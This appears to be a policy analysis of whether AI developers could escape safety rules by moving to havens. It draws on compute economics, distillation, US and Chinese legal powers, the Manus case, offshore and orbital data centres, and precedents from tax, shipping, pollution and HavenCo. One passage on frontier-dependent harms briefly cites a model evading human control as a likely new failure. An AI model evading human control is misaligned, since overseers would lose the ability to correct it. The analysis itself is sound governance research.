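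In Fogelson and colleagues' simplified model, halving an AI system's error rate takes about 90 times as much compute, so a developer with a thousandth of the leader's compute would have a system that makes about three times as many errors. The extra errors matter a great deal if one mistake ruins the result, but hardly at all if the task allows many attempts.

Both 2025 papers concern pretraining, which is losing importance. Qian, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, cites an estimate that pretraining's share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute would fall from 67% in early 2024 to 7% by late 2026. Later stages, in which models learn by trial and error, may work differently, and Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson say they are uncertain whether their model applies there.

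### What a small developer can borrow

A small developer need not wait for efficiency to improve if it can use a model that someone else has already paid to train. The easiest way is to download an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can copy and run. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by four months on average, compared with its earlier figure of three months.

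Other measures show a larger gap. In late November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cited a September estimate of a three-to-six-month lag and said it could grow to nine months. The leading Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's index, against 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. These comparisons leave out the leading laboratories' unreleased models.

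Even a nine-month lag is far shorter than 6.3 years. But a small developer that downloads a model gets whatever a much larger developer chose to train and release. It can download the model from almost anywhere, and it still needs chips to run it or train it further. If the large developers stopped releasing models, moving to a haven would not give a small developer a substitute for them.

Distillation, or training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, gives a developer more control over what it copies. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that distillation has many legitimate uses, such as making smaller versions of a company's own models. Some developers distill other companies' models without permission. According to 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, Anthropic says Alibaba exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude models in three months.

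Epoch AI estimates from a few imperfect cases that distillation can cut the compute needed for broad ability several-fold, but probably not tenfold. Training Qwen2.5 models on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1 cut the pretraining compute needed several-fold on a test of science questions and far more on a mathematics test. Olmo 3 matched or beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training text, but distillation was only part of its method.

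A model's size limits how much it can learn from another model's outputs. R1 scored 71.5% on the science test. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on its outputs scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion parameters scored 33.8%. If distillation cut the computing power a developer needed to a quarter, the wait in the original example would fall from 6.3 years to 5.0. The saving could be much larger for a narrow skill.

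ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and look for signs of large-scale copying to try to stop unauthorised distillation. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that these measures have reduced the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%, but it expects distillers to find ways around them. Hiding the reasoning protects programming skills less, because customers can still see the model's code and actions.

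Decentralised training spreads a single run over chips at many sites. It could let several owners pool their hardware, but it does not reduce the number of operations the run requires. A run the size of Grok 4's would occupy about 32,000 H100s for nine months at a third of peak speed, even if slow connections between the sites did not slow the run. Those chips would cost more than $1 billion at the H100's release price. Decentralised training could help a group with many scattered chips, but it would not give a developer with only 20 chips any more of them.

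### What happens with a sixteenfold gap

Chinese laboratories are the best real-world test of how much borrowing can help a developer with less compute. The Institute for Progress (IFP), another Washington think tank, has estimated the effect. According to ChinaTalk's account of the calculation, the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese laboratories rent abroad. Based on how capability has grown with compute in the past, IFP calculates that this advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. The observed lead is about 6.5 months, and IFP attributes the difference to distillation. That is equivalent to giving the Chinese companies four times as many chips.

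The 13 months fit the growth rates given earlier. If compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency 2.8-fold, the frontier's effective compute grows 14-fold a year. A sixteenfold difference then amounts to ln(16) / ln(14) years, or just under 13 months. By the same formula, a developer with a thousandth of the leaders' compute would be about 2.6 years behind, provided its own compute also grew fivefold a year. If its compute stayed the same, it would fall further behind.

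The share due to distillation is much less certain. IFP based its estimate partly on a few experiments, such as those with R1, and the estimate happens to account for the entire shortfall, although other factors could explain some of it. ChinaTalk points out that a follower can also buy training data more cheaply a few months later, learn from published research or benefit from theft. Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee that distillation improves models only to a limited extent and does not fully explain Chinese progress. Lin Feng reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that the Chinese company Moonshot attributes the gains in its Kimi K3 model to design changes and denies that they came from distillation.

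The size of the lead also varies, from four to 14 months with an average of seven, according to Epoch AI. Compute still matters to the followers. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all the chips it rents abroad.

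These companies all have substantial computing power. A sixteenth of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 would be about 109,000 H100-equivalents. Their record shows that a developer with a large cluster can stay within a year of the frontier by borrowing from those ahead, but not that a developer with a few dozen chips could do the same.

### Which harms depend on the frontier

Models need only a fixed level of ability to cause some harms. Fogelson and colleagues give the examples of reproducing a known software vulnerability, automating a phishing campaign and guiding a novice through key steps in making a biological or chemical weapon. Once a model can do these things reliably, a better one adds much less danger. The compute needed to reach that level keeps falling, and open-weight releases may give small developers the ability sooner. Governments can delay this by controlling chips, but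 closing havens would do little, because small developers elsewhere would reach the same level at about the same time. Defences such as fixing software and screening orders for dangerous biological materials would work wherever the model came from.

Other harms depend on how a model compares with the best models others have. An attacker may need a model at least as good as the defender's to break into a system protected by the best available AI. A company or state seeking power over its rivals needs abilities they lack. New kinds of failure, such as a model evading human control, are also likely to appear first in the most capable systems. A small developer cannot cause these harms just by catching up with last year's models, even if no law restricts it.

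A third group depends on how much compute a developer has for running models. Someone who wants to attack thousands of targets at once, or keep many AI agents working on research, needs chips to run every copy. Heim's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* argues similarly that even if Chinese models equalled American ones, the United States would have far more compute to run them. A haven doesn't help a small developer here unless it also provides the chips.

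A haven would most plausibly help small developers indirectly. If other countries stopped companies from releasing dangerous open-weight models, a large developer in a haven could still train and publish one. Small developers everywhere could then download it without having to move to the haven, years before they could train their own.

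## Whether a frontier developer could relocate

A large developer in a haven could train a dangerous model and release it to everyone, but it would first have to relocate or move its training there. Moving only the training is far easier, because a developer can rent or build a data centre in another country and keep its headquarters, staff and bank accounts at home, as OpenAI is doing with Stargate UAE. But its home government can still give it orders about that site.

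Opening an office abroad does even less to weaken a home government's control over a company. According to The Business Times' *Singapore courts AI firms in edge over its rival Hong Kong*, more than 40 AI companies opened or announced an office in Singapore in 2026. Almost half were American, including Anthropic, and Singapore appealed to the companies mainly as a base for business in Asia. A company relocates, as the term is used here, only when it moves so much of its operations that its home government loses control over it.

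### What an American company would have to take along

*Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* (2026), a post by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, explains why relocation would probably fail for an American developer. It considers a developer that wants to escape restrictive federal rules or a government that is using its power against the company. To become independent, the developer would need to move its chips, employees, money and intellectual property. If it kept renting computing power from Amazon or Microsoft, the US government could still put pressure on it through them.

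The argument's legal basis is strongest for chips. Taking a controlled chip out of the United States counts as an export even if nobody sells it, and the president can change the list of controlled items without a vote in Congress. A simpler obstacle for OpenAI and Anthropic is that they rent most of their chips, largely from American companies that would stay behind.

The president could use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to stop money and model weights (a model's trained parameters) from leaving the country. The act lets a president who has declared an emergency block transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest, and violators can go to prison. Almost any move abroad would involve such a transaction. But the act requires an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad, and here the threat would come from an American company. Redwood Research expects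 that a broad reading of this requirement would cover frontier AI leaving US control. It also thinks a recent ruling against President Trump's tariffs matters little here, because tariffs are taxes and blocking these transactions would be an outright ban. Both are predictions about how courts would apply the law to a new case.

The power over weights is less certain than the power over money. The act exempts "information or informational materials", and in 2020 federal judges relied on that exemption to halt restrictions on TikTok. It is unclear whether the exemption also protects model weights. One reader of the Redwood post also doubted that weights were under export control. The Biden administration's short-lived rule of January 2025 would have controlled the weights of the most powerful closed models, and a president who wanted to stop a developer from leaving could restore that control.

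A company that managed to relocate would still need new chips and a bank. The US government could threaten to cut chip manufacturers off from American equipment and software if they supplied the company. Any international bank that wanted to keep doing business in the United States would have to turn the company away, which would make even paying salaries difficult. The United States has the legal powers to do this, and it has already used export law to restrict Huawei's chip supply. How well these powers would work depends on whether foreign suppliers and banks value American business more than the new customer, and nearly all of them would.

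A frontier developer also could not relocate unnoticed. Hundreds or thousands of employees would have to know about the plan. Redwood Research notes that smugglers often move chips in batches of a few thousand. At 3,000 H100s a batch, moving the compute that OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 would take about 580 shipments. Smugglers may have brought a comparable quantity into China, but over several years and for many buyers, whereas a frontier developer would have to empty its data centres while the government was already watching it. Weights are much easier to copy than chips are to move, but a highly capable model that appeared abroad without a large training run behind it would reveal the theft.

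That leaves what Redwood Research calls a "cut losses and escape" strategy, in which the founders leave with their own money and what they remember. Redwood accepts that the government probably could not prevent this. But the company would lose its competitive position unless it was already far ahead.

### Whether a president would use these powers

All of this assumes that the president would want to stop the company, which is a political forecast. Redwood Research compares the departure of a frontier developer to Lockheed Martin announcing a move to Canada, and expects weeks of front-page coverage and demands for drastic action. As evidence it cites the government's purchase of a tenth of Intel and the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which treats American dominance in AI as a matter of national security. It also argues that blocking a departure is legally easier than nationalising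 a company, since a president cannot seize private property without Congress. The government could therefore stop AI companies from leaving well before it could take them over.

Readers of the post were less sure of the politics. One asked how the forecast fitted with a president who was working hard to let Nvidia sell chips to China, and warned against underestimating the forces of capitalism. The author called this fair but weak evidence and gave three reasons why chip sales differ from relocation. The profits and jobs from selling chips stay in the United States. Supporters can argue that the sales make other countries dependent on American technology. And a government can stop chip sales later, but it would struggle to bring back a company that had left.

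Since then the US government has become less lenient. According to The Standard's *Singapore in damage control after Nvidia scandal exposes China loophole*, new US rules in November 2026 require data centres anywhere in the world to hold a US licence before they provide large amounts of advanced computing power to companies based in China. This supports the view that the government will act when AI becomes a political emergency. But it had been restricting chip sales to China for four years by then, and it closed the rental gap only after a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive.

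A slow departure might therefore work better than a sudden one. Another reader pointed out that a company planning two or more years ahead need not move existing hardware, because only the location of the next generation of chips matters. Foreign companies such as France's Mistral already hire people from American laboratories and buy American chips, and the US government either does not object or helps. The author agreed that staff can leave, but not with the intellectual property, the money or enough chips, and thought that a clear exodus would provoke a response that gradual departures do not.

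Redwood Research expects a backlash against gradual moves too, but its evidence for this is thinner. It cites the Biden administration's short-lived rule, which would also have made companies keep at least half their compute in the United States. Each step of a slow move, such as a data centre in the Gulf or a research office in Europe, also looks like ordinary business and earns money for American suppliers. A developer could get far with such a move before anyone had a reason to stop it. Even then, it would still depend on American chips and banks, so it would have gained bargaining power rather than independence.

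Readers also disagreed about where a company could go. One thought that only the United States, China and the European Union had enough wealth and power, and that smaller countries would be too exposed to pressure from one of them. Another suggested Canada, and the author thought that many countries, such as Saudi Arabia, could work if the company found financing. Redwood Research does not expect an alliance to protect the destination country. The United States has pushed foreign banks to disclose Americans' accounts. It has also used secondary sanctions to make European companies comply with its policy on Iran; these sanctions penalise third parties for dealing with a sanctioned country. Money may be the biggest constraint. One reader put venture investment in 2025 at $340 billion in the United States and $58 billion in Europe, and thought this difference alone settled the matter.

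### Threats to leave and what came of them

Others expect developers to get around burdensome rules quite easily. In United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* (2026), the university's rector, Tshilidzi Marwala, compares them to merchants who avoided a king's tax by docking a few miles along the coast. He writes that when a country's safety audits become too burdensome, developers "might move development" to a country with fewer restrictions, but he gives no example of one that has. Marwala adds that large companies can afford lawyers to deal with dozens of regimes while start-ups often cannot, which gives the largest developers the least reason to move.

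Marwala's claim and Redwood Research's are compatible if "development" means a training run. A developer can train a model abroad while remaining under its home government's authority, and may do so to avoid a rule that applies only to work done in its home country. The two claims conflict only over whether the company itself could also move abroad.

So far, the largest developers have mostly threatened to leave rather than actually left. In May 2023, while the EU was negotiating the AI Act, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would try to comply but would stop operating in Europe if it could not. That would have meant withdrawing a product from the European market, since OpenAI had no headquarters there to move. Two days later, he said OpenAI had no plans to leave. The company then opened an office in Dublin, and in 2025 it signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose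 models.

OpenAI gave a similar warning in California in August 2024, when it opposed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophic harm. It said the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Scott Wiener, the senator behind the bill, replied that it would apply to any company doing business in California, wherever it had its headquarters. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, then signed the milder SB 53 a year later. In 2025 the press reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California if the state blocked the company's restructuring. OpenAI denied that it planned to leave. The state's attorney general accepted the restructuring that October, on terms that included a commitment by OpenAI to stay in California.

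None of these episodes ended in a departure, but the threats may still have been sincere, because a government that softens a rule to keep a company never finds out whether the company would have left. A threat to leave California is also much more credible than a threat to leave the United States. Tesla moved its headquarters from Palo Alto to Texas in 2021, and export law did not restrict the move.

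### Manus, a company that did move

Manus, which started in China, is the best-documented case of an AI company trying to move out of a great power's reach. It makes an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as research or building a website with little supervision. The agent runs on large models from other companies, including Anthropic and Alibaba, and Manus does not train its own. It therefore had no large training cluster to move, and relocating should have been much easier for it than for a frontier developer.

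American law first put pressure on Manus to relocate. In spring 2025 the Silicon Valley investor Benchmark led a $75 million investment in the company. Semafor's *US Treasury examining Benchmark Capital’s ties to Chinese startup Manus AI* (2025) reported that the Treasury then asked whether the deal fell under new limits on American investment in Chinese AI. Benchmark's lawyers had advised that the limits did not apply, because Manus trained no models of its own and its parent company, Butterfly Effect, was incorporated in the Cayman Islands.

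That July, Manus shut its Chinese offices, laid off dozens of people and moved to Singapore. It did not ask for Chinese approval, according to Business Standard's *China orders Meta to unwind $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*. In December Meta bought the company for about $2 billion, and China's commerce ministry opened an investigation within days. In March 2026 regulators summoned two of the founders to Beijing and later barred them from leaving the country. On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, ordered the parties to undo the deal.

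The agency relied on its power to review foreign investment for national security. *The Manus Decision* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Morgan Lewis, explains that China's list of export-controlled technologies did not clearly cover AI agents or large language models. A security review does not depend on such a list and can reverse a completed deal. Although the company was Singaporean, the regulators considered where its engineers had developed the technology. *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026) likewise concludes that a business that moves its headquarters and cuts its domestic staff is still subject to Chinese review if its technology, people or data remain closely tied to China.

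Morgan Lewis argues that China's ability to enforce such an order depends on the ties that remain. China had a good deal of leverage over Manus because two founders were in the country and could not leave, and its buyer, Meta, earns billions of dollars a year from Chinese advertisers. A company whose founders had no family in China, and whose buyer did no business there, would have been harder to reach.

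The sale was reversed over the summer. The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026) reported in June that early investors planned to buy the company back for $2 billion and that Manus was considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China. Caixin's *Manus恢复独立公司运营 腾讯等原股东向Meta购回Manus* (2026) reported in August that Tencent and other original shareholders had bought it back. According to Global Times' *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations*, Manus announced its return to independence on 1 September.

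China stopped an American company from owning Manus and drew it closer to Chinese investors and customers, but Manus did not move back to China. In October, Boursorama's *La start-up d'IA Manus lève plus de 500 millions de dollars* still described it as based in Singapore. By then it had raised more than $500 million, at a reported valuation of twice Meta's price, and two of its founders had appeared at a product launch in Singapore. It was also hiring teams to build products for the Chinese market, which it had abandoned when it left China.

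Morgan Lewis warns that companies that try the same thing may face restrictions from both governments, because China's claim of authority over a company that has left gives American regulators a reason to treat it as still Chinese. This is a prediction by lawyers who advise on such deals, but it fits what happened to Manus, which faced an American inquiry before it moved and a Chinese order afterwards.

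### Who still gets out

China has since tightened its controls. Lim and Loo (2026), in *China's new investment rules impact overseas expansion*, describe rules in force since 1 July that extend official supervision to the whole life of an overseas investment. The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026) reports that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now need permission for even short trips abroad. In October the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The controls would cover models deployed overseas but not foreign customers' access to a model through an online interface.

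Hindustan Times' *China’s AI entrepreneurs are trying to leave the country*, from December 2026, finds that founders are still leaving, but more discreetly, and that some now arrive in Singapore with little more than an idea and build the company there. American capital is the main attraction. The managers of one small Singapore-registered company, whose engineering contractors are mostly in Chengdu, believe it would be worth 10 to 15 times as much in the United States as in China. Several new arrivals gave the travel restrictions as a reason not to return, so the controls may be driving out some of the people they are meant to keep.

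The less a developer has to move, the more easily it can relocate. A founder with an idea can board a plane, but a developer with a million chips needs licences, banks and a power supply. This is a problem for any theory that havens attract frontier development, because the developers who would gain most from a haven's looser rules are also the ones their governments have the most reason and the most means to keep.

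### Special zones

A developer that finds no suitable country might look to a special economic zone, an area where a state suspends some of its laws to attract business. The state keeps its sovereignty over the land and decides which laws to suspend. Abu Dhabi's financial zone, for example, applies English common law to commercial disputes, but the Emirates' criminal law remains in force there. A zone also cannot waive another country's export controls.

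Zones exist and are affordable, but they add little for frontier AI because most countries have no frontier safety law for a zone to exempt anyone from. Saudi Arabia has considered using zones for nearly the opposite purpose. A draft law it published in April 2025 would let data centres in the country operate under a foreign state's law, so that foreign governments and companies would trust them with their data.

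A zone can also lose its status. Próspera, a privately run zone in Honduras with its own business regulations, began under a 2013 law. The Honduran congress repealed that law in 2022, and in 2024 the country's supreme court declared such zones unconstitutional. Próspera's American parent company is seeking almost $11 billion in compensation through arbitration. A developer would hesitate to put billions of dollars' worth of chips in a place with that history. It would also need enough power, and the largest AI sites need about a gigawatt, roughly half of Honduras's peak demand.

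### Data centres at sea

A data centre on a ship or barge is under the coastal state's authority while in that state's waters. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea places ships on the high seas under the jurisdiction of the country whose flag they fly. Flying no flag would be worse for a developer than flying the flag of a strict country, because any country's warships may board a ship without one. Up to 200 nautical miles from shore, the coastal state also has jurisdiction over artificial islands and fixed installations that serve an economic purpose, so a platform would have to stand beyond that distance, in deep water, to escape it.

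A developer could easily register a vessel in a country with permissive rules. But other countries would not be bound by those rules, and US law would still apply at sea to an American operator or American-controlled chips.

The floating data centres built so far are small and close to land. Nautilus Data Technologies opened one of about seven megawatts in 2021 on a barge in the port of Stockton, where Californian and federal law apply. It used the water for cooling, not to avoid regulation. In 2023 an art project called Del Complex attracted wide attention by posing as a company with plans for armed barges full of H100s in international waters, beyond the reach of AI rules.

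A floating frontier data centre would need its own power station. The largest power ships, which supply electricity to coastal grids, generate less than 500 megawatts each, so a gigawatt site would need at least three and a constant supply of fuel. It would also need a fast data link to shore and protection from salt and storms. The chips would cost as much as they do on land, so only a company or state that could already afford a frontier data centre could afford a floating one. The site would be less reliable than one on land, and any navy could find it.

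### Data centres in orbit

Data centres in orbit would also be subject to law. Under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the state that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction and control over it. Article VI makes states responsible for what their companies do in space and requires them to authorise and continually supervise it. A haven could register an orbital data centre if it was one of the states launching it, which includes a state that pays another country to launch it. The treaty would then require the haven to supervise the satellite, but not to test the AI models on board.

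In November 2025 the American start-up Starcloud launched a satellite carrying a single H100, on which it trained a very small language model. Google has announced plans to launch two test satellites carrying its own AI chips by early 2027. In January 2026 SpaceX asked the US Federal Communications Commission for permission to operate up to a million satellites as orbital data centres.

A frontier training run would need far more than one chip. A hundred thousand H100s draw about 70 megawatts for the chips alone, nearly 600 times the maximum output of the International Space Station's solar panels. The satellites would also have to shed the heat from the chips and exchange results fast enough to act as one cluster. Only a few companies and states could attempt this. Redwood Research points out that a developer with data centres in space would still depend on the same chip supply chain as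 everyone else. SpaceX, which owns rockets and a frontier laboratory, is the developer best placed to try, but it needs American licences to launch.

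## Evidence from tax, shipping, pollution and data havens

No frontier developer is known to have left a country to escape a safety law, so the best evidence about havens comes from other industries. Companies have long booked profits in low-tax countries, registered ships under foreign flags and built factories where environmental rules are weak. In 2000, a start-up opened a data haven on a platform in the North Sea. In each case, how much moved depended mostly on how easily owners could move the asset and whether they still needed markets or suppliers in the countries they were avoiding.

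### Tax havens

A multinational company shifts profits when it earns money in one country and books it in another where taxes are lower. For example, it can transfer a patent to a subsidiary in a tax haven and have its other subsidiaries pay royalties to use it. *The Missing Profits of Nations* (Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman, 2022) estimates the scale of profit shifting by comparing foreign-owned and local companies within each haven. In Ireland in 2015, foreign-owned companies made about $8 in profit for every dollar they paid in wages, while local companies made about 50 cents. If foreign-owned and local companies in each haven would have had the same ratio of profits to wages without profit shifting, multinationals moved $616 billion into havens that year, or 36% of the profits they made outside their home countries.

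Tørsløv and colleagues found that differences in capital, such as machinery, could explain at most a tenth of the gap in profitability between foreign and local companies. Fuest, Greil and colleagues (2022) gave a lower estimate of profit shifting in *Global Profit Shifting of Multinational Companies*, using confidential reports that more than 3,600 large multinationals had filed with tax authorities. They estimated that these companies shifted €242 billion a year, or 16% of their global profits. This percentage is not directly comparable with the earlier one for shifted profits, because it includes profits that companies make at home.

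Companies that shift profits to low-tax places move little else there. In Fuest and colleagues' data, companies book 7% of their profits in places with effective tax rates below 5%, but have only 3% of their tangible assets and 0.4% of their employees there.

The largest companies do most of the profit shifting. Fuest and colleagues attribute 60% of it to the largest tenth of their sample, which already excludes companies with revenue below €750 million. Using South African tax returns, which also cover smaller firms, Wier and Reynolds (2018) found that the top tenth of foreign-owned firms accounted for 98% of the estimated tax loss. *The Dominant Role of Large Firms in Profit Shifting*, a later article on South African returns, also finds that a few very large firms dominate. Large companies shift more partly because they earn most of the profits, but they also shift a larger share of what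 they earn. UNU-WIDER's *The impact of tax havens on South African revenue* (2019) reports that the biggest multinationals shift 78% of their profits on average and the smallest half shift none. A likely reason is that offshore subsidiaries and tax advisers cost too much for a company with little profit to shift.

Home governments can reduce the use of havens without closing any of them. Gidron, Wier and Zucman, in *Global profit shifting, 1975–2023*, estimate that the share of foreign profits shifted to havens had fallen slightly by 2023, to 34%, although the amount had grown to $1,038 billion. The decline since 2018 came entirely from American companies, whose share fell from more than 50% to 41% after the United States cut its corporate tax rate and introduced a minimum tax on some foreign income. The share for other companies rose from 27% to 31%. The timing does not prove that the American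 law caused the fall. Political support for such measures can also fade. More than 130 countries and territories agreed on a 15% minimum tax in 2021, but in 2026 the signatories exempted American companies from parts of it.

Companies can move profits easily, using contracts and accounting entries. A frontier developer could assign legal ownership of a model to a subsidiary in a haven just as easily, but training the model requires physical computing hardware. The tax evidence therefore probably overstates how much frontier development would move, though it does support the view that havens mainly serve those who already have resources.

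### Flags of convenience

Ships are physical assets, but their owners can change the law that governs them almost as easily as companies can move profits. Some countries let foreign owners register ships under their flag, and so under their law at sea, with low taxes and few conditions. Critics call these flags of convenience. American owners began using Panama's flag in the 1920s, partly to avoid Prohibition and American labour law. Today more than 70% of the world's merchant tonnage sails under a flag other than that of its owner's country. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together have more than 40% of the world's tonnage, and an American company in Virginia runs Liberia's register. The Convention on the Law of the Sea requires a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag state, but governments have never agreed on what that means.

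Shipping shows that nearly a whole industry can register its assets in havens when registration is cheap and the assets can still operate anywhere. But cargo ships have to call at ports in other states. In 1978 the *Amoco Cadiz*, a tanker under the Liberian flag, broke up off Brittany and spilled its oil. Four years later, 14 European maritime authorities signed the Paris Memorandum, under which they inspect foreign ships in their ports and share the results, a system called port state control. Inspectors can detain an unsafe ship until the owner repairs it, and authorities can ban repeat offenders. The authorities also hold ships to the main safety treaties even if the flag state never joined them.

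Port states rank flags by their ships' record and inspect ships from poorly ranked flags more often. This gives owners a reason to choose a well-ranked flag and registers a reason to turn bad ships away. Liberia and the Marshall Islands have been among the better-ranked flags in recent years. Port states have therefore recovered a good deal of control over safety, though not over where owners pay tax. They also cannot control ships that avoid their ports, such as the "shadow fleet" of ageing tankers that carries sanctioned oil between countries willing to receive it.

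Whether safety laws can apply to a developer in a haven depends on whether it needs access to a regulated market. If it trains a model in the haven and then sells it in Europe, safety laws can apply at that point, much as port inspections apply to a ship that needs to use Rotterdam. The comparison with shipping is weaker in other respects. An inspector can check a hull for corrosion, but there is no equally reliable test for a dangerous model. A developer can also use a model internally or publish its weights without needing permission to enter a market.

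### Polluting industry

The pollution haven hypothesis holds that strict environmental rules drive polluting industries to countries with weak ones. Economists have had trouble finding much of an effect. *Footloose and Pollution-Free* (Ederington, Levinson and Minier, 2005) compared pollution-control costs with trade in 382 American manufacturing industries between 1978 and 1992. When an industry's environmental costs rose by 20% relative to those of other industries, its net imports rose by less than 1%, too little to distinguish from chance.

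The costs were small, at about 1% of what the average industry spent on materials. Most American trade was also with other rich countries, which had similar rules. For trade with countries outside the OECD, the effect was about five times as large, so a 20% rise in costs went with roughly 4% more net imports.

Heavy industry is also hard to move. Cement is so expensive to transport that its makers have to stay near their customers. The owner of a paper mill would have to repeat a large investment to move elsewhere. Carpet mills benefit from sharing workers and know-how with other mills nearby. Ederington and colleagues found that the industries with the highest pollution costs tended to be the least mobile, so averages across industries hid the effect of these costs on imports. Among polluting industries that could move easily, higher costs did increase imports.

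Later reviews agree that the effect is real but modest. *The impacts of environmental regulations on competitiveness* finds some adverse effects on trade, jobs and plant location in the short run, mostly in industries that pollute heavily or use a lot of energy. It calls these effects small compared with general trends in production. A 2014 policy brief with the same title adds that jobs are more likely to move within a country than abroad, because companies face lower barriers within a country. This fits the finding that an AI developer's threat to leave California is more credible than a threat to leave the United States.

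Newer evidence comes from climate policy, in studies of carbon leakage, the rise in emissions elsewhere when one country cuts its own. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) reviews 64 studies of schemes that require companies to hold permits for their emissions. In the modelling studies, leakage cancels 27% of the reduction on average, but the estimates range from −8% to 90%. Studies of what companies did found that some had shifted investment away from the EU's scheme and from Chinese pilot schemes, while results for trade in goods were mixed. According to VoxEU, most scholars think leakage from the EU scheme has been limited so far, but this may not last under stricter EU rules.

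Pollution can also move without any company relocating. *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade*, which covers 49 countries from 2000 to 2020, finds that when a country tightens its climate policy alone, the emissions embodied in its imports rise. Existing factories abroad can gain market share. Strict AI rules could likewise cause a country to lose market share to foreign developers, even if none of its own developers left. However, those foreign developers would need more chips to expand, and they cannot obtain chips as freely as a steelmaker can obtain ore.

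A frontier data centre is expensive to build, like a paper mill, and tends to cluster with others, like a carpet mill. Unlike a cement works, it can serve customers from much further away, because its product travels over a network at almost no cost. Its owner also has to replace the chips every few years and can put the next generation somewhere else. As in the carbon studies, the warning sign is therefore new investment going abroad while existing plants stay where they are. However, compliance costs are too small a share of the investment in the largest AI models to persuade many companies to build elsewhere.

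### HavenCo

HavenCo, a data-hosting company based on Sealand, is the closest precedent for a place that offers computing beyond the reach of other countries' laws. Grimmelmann (2012) tells its history in *Sealand, HavenCo, and the Rule of Law*, drawing on company documents, British government files and the founders' accounts. Sealand is a Second World War anti-aircraft platform seven miles off the English coast. Roy Bates, a former pirate radio broadcaster, occupied it in the 1960s and declared it a principality. An English court acquitted him of firearms charges in 1968 because the platform stood outside British waters, but Britain extended its waters to 12 miles in 1987. Neither Britain nor the United States recognised Sealand as a state.

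In 2000 Sean Hastings, Ryan Lackey and other entrepreneurs agreed with the Bates family to put servers on the platform. Their company, HavenCo, would host gambling sites, pornography and company records that foreign courts could not seize. It banned spam, hacking, child pornography and laundering drug money. The founders predicted annual revenue of up to $65 million by the end of the third year. They got about ten customers, most of them gambling sites.

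Some of HavenCo's problems were practical. Lackey estimated that hosting on Sealand cost ten times as much as on land. The company that provided its cable connection went bankrupt in the dot-com crash, causing a two-month outage, and the satellite link was only about as fast as a good home connection. Britain could have pressured HavenCo's network suppliers, but Grimmelmann notes that the crash did more to cut Sealand off than any government did.

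HavenCo's larger problem was that most potential customers were better off either obeying the law or ignoring it. A company could keep its email on Sealand, but its managers lived on land, where a judge could order them to produce the email and jail them if they refused. Gambling sites needed to take payments, so they had to incorporate in the countries where their customers lived, and they usually bought hosting there too. Lackey concluded that "sovereignty alone has little value without commercial support from banks, etc." One customer sold unauthorised accelerators for IBM computers and settled a lawsuit with IBM. Customers with lawful but controversial material could often find an ordinary host in a more tolerant country. HavenCo's one publicly confirmed client, the Tibetan government in exile, later used a company in Arkansas.

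HavenCo's founders also had no protection from their hosts, the Bates family. In 2002 the family turned down a plan to stream films from Sealand because it feared that the United States would press Britain to act. Lackey complained that HavenCo had more restrictions than an American internet provider. That November the family agreed to take over the company and restructure its debts. Lackey says they broke the agreement within days, locked him out and kept his computers, though Bates's son disputes his account. Sealand had no independent court to settle the matter, and Grimmelmann concludes that HavenCo failed because it had too little law rather than too much.

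HavenCo failed because it depended on outsiders, and a frontier developer would depend on them far more. The developer would also have to trust the host state not to seize hardware worth billions of dollars. But HavenCo was a small, badly organised company on a platform that nobody recognised as a country, so its failure is weak evidence of what a rich and established state could offer. According to Gidron and colleagues, the three havens that receive the most shifted profits are Ireland, the Netherlands and Singapore, all of which have working courts. HavenCo also had few customers, partly because most of what it permitted was already legal somewhere more convenient. Under today's mild rules, most frontier AI development is also already legal in more convenient places.

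### Chips and model weights

HavenCo lost much of its purpose when copying became easy. File-sharing networks let people spread a file over so many home computers that no government could remove it, so nobody needed a haven to host it. Model weights are also files, and a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which a 10-gigabit connection can copy in about 13 minutes. Chips are far harder to move than weights, and power grids can't be shipped.

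The pollution evidence is therefore the better guide to where developers will train models, because training requires heavy equipment that is expensive to move. Once they have trained a model, they can move its weights as freely as companies move profits.

This also makes low relocation rates less reassuring for AI than for polluting industries. If 1% of the steel industry moves to a country with weak rules, about 1% of its pollution moves too, and governments can still tighten the rules later. But if a single developer in a haven published a dangerous model's weights, no government could take them back.

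## How US export law follows chips and rented computing abroad

Chips are slow and costly to move, so a state that controls them can influence AI training in countries where its safety laws do not apply. The United States does this through export law. Its rules cover chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan and that Malaysian companies install in Malaysia. Since November 2026 they have also covered some of the computing power that foreign data centres rent out. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, writes the rules under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

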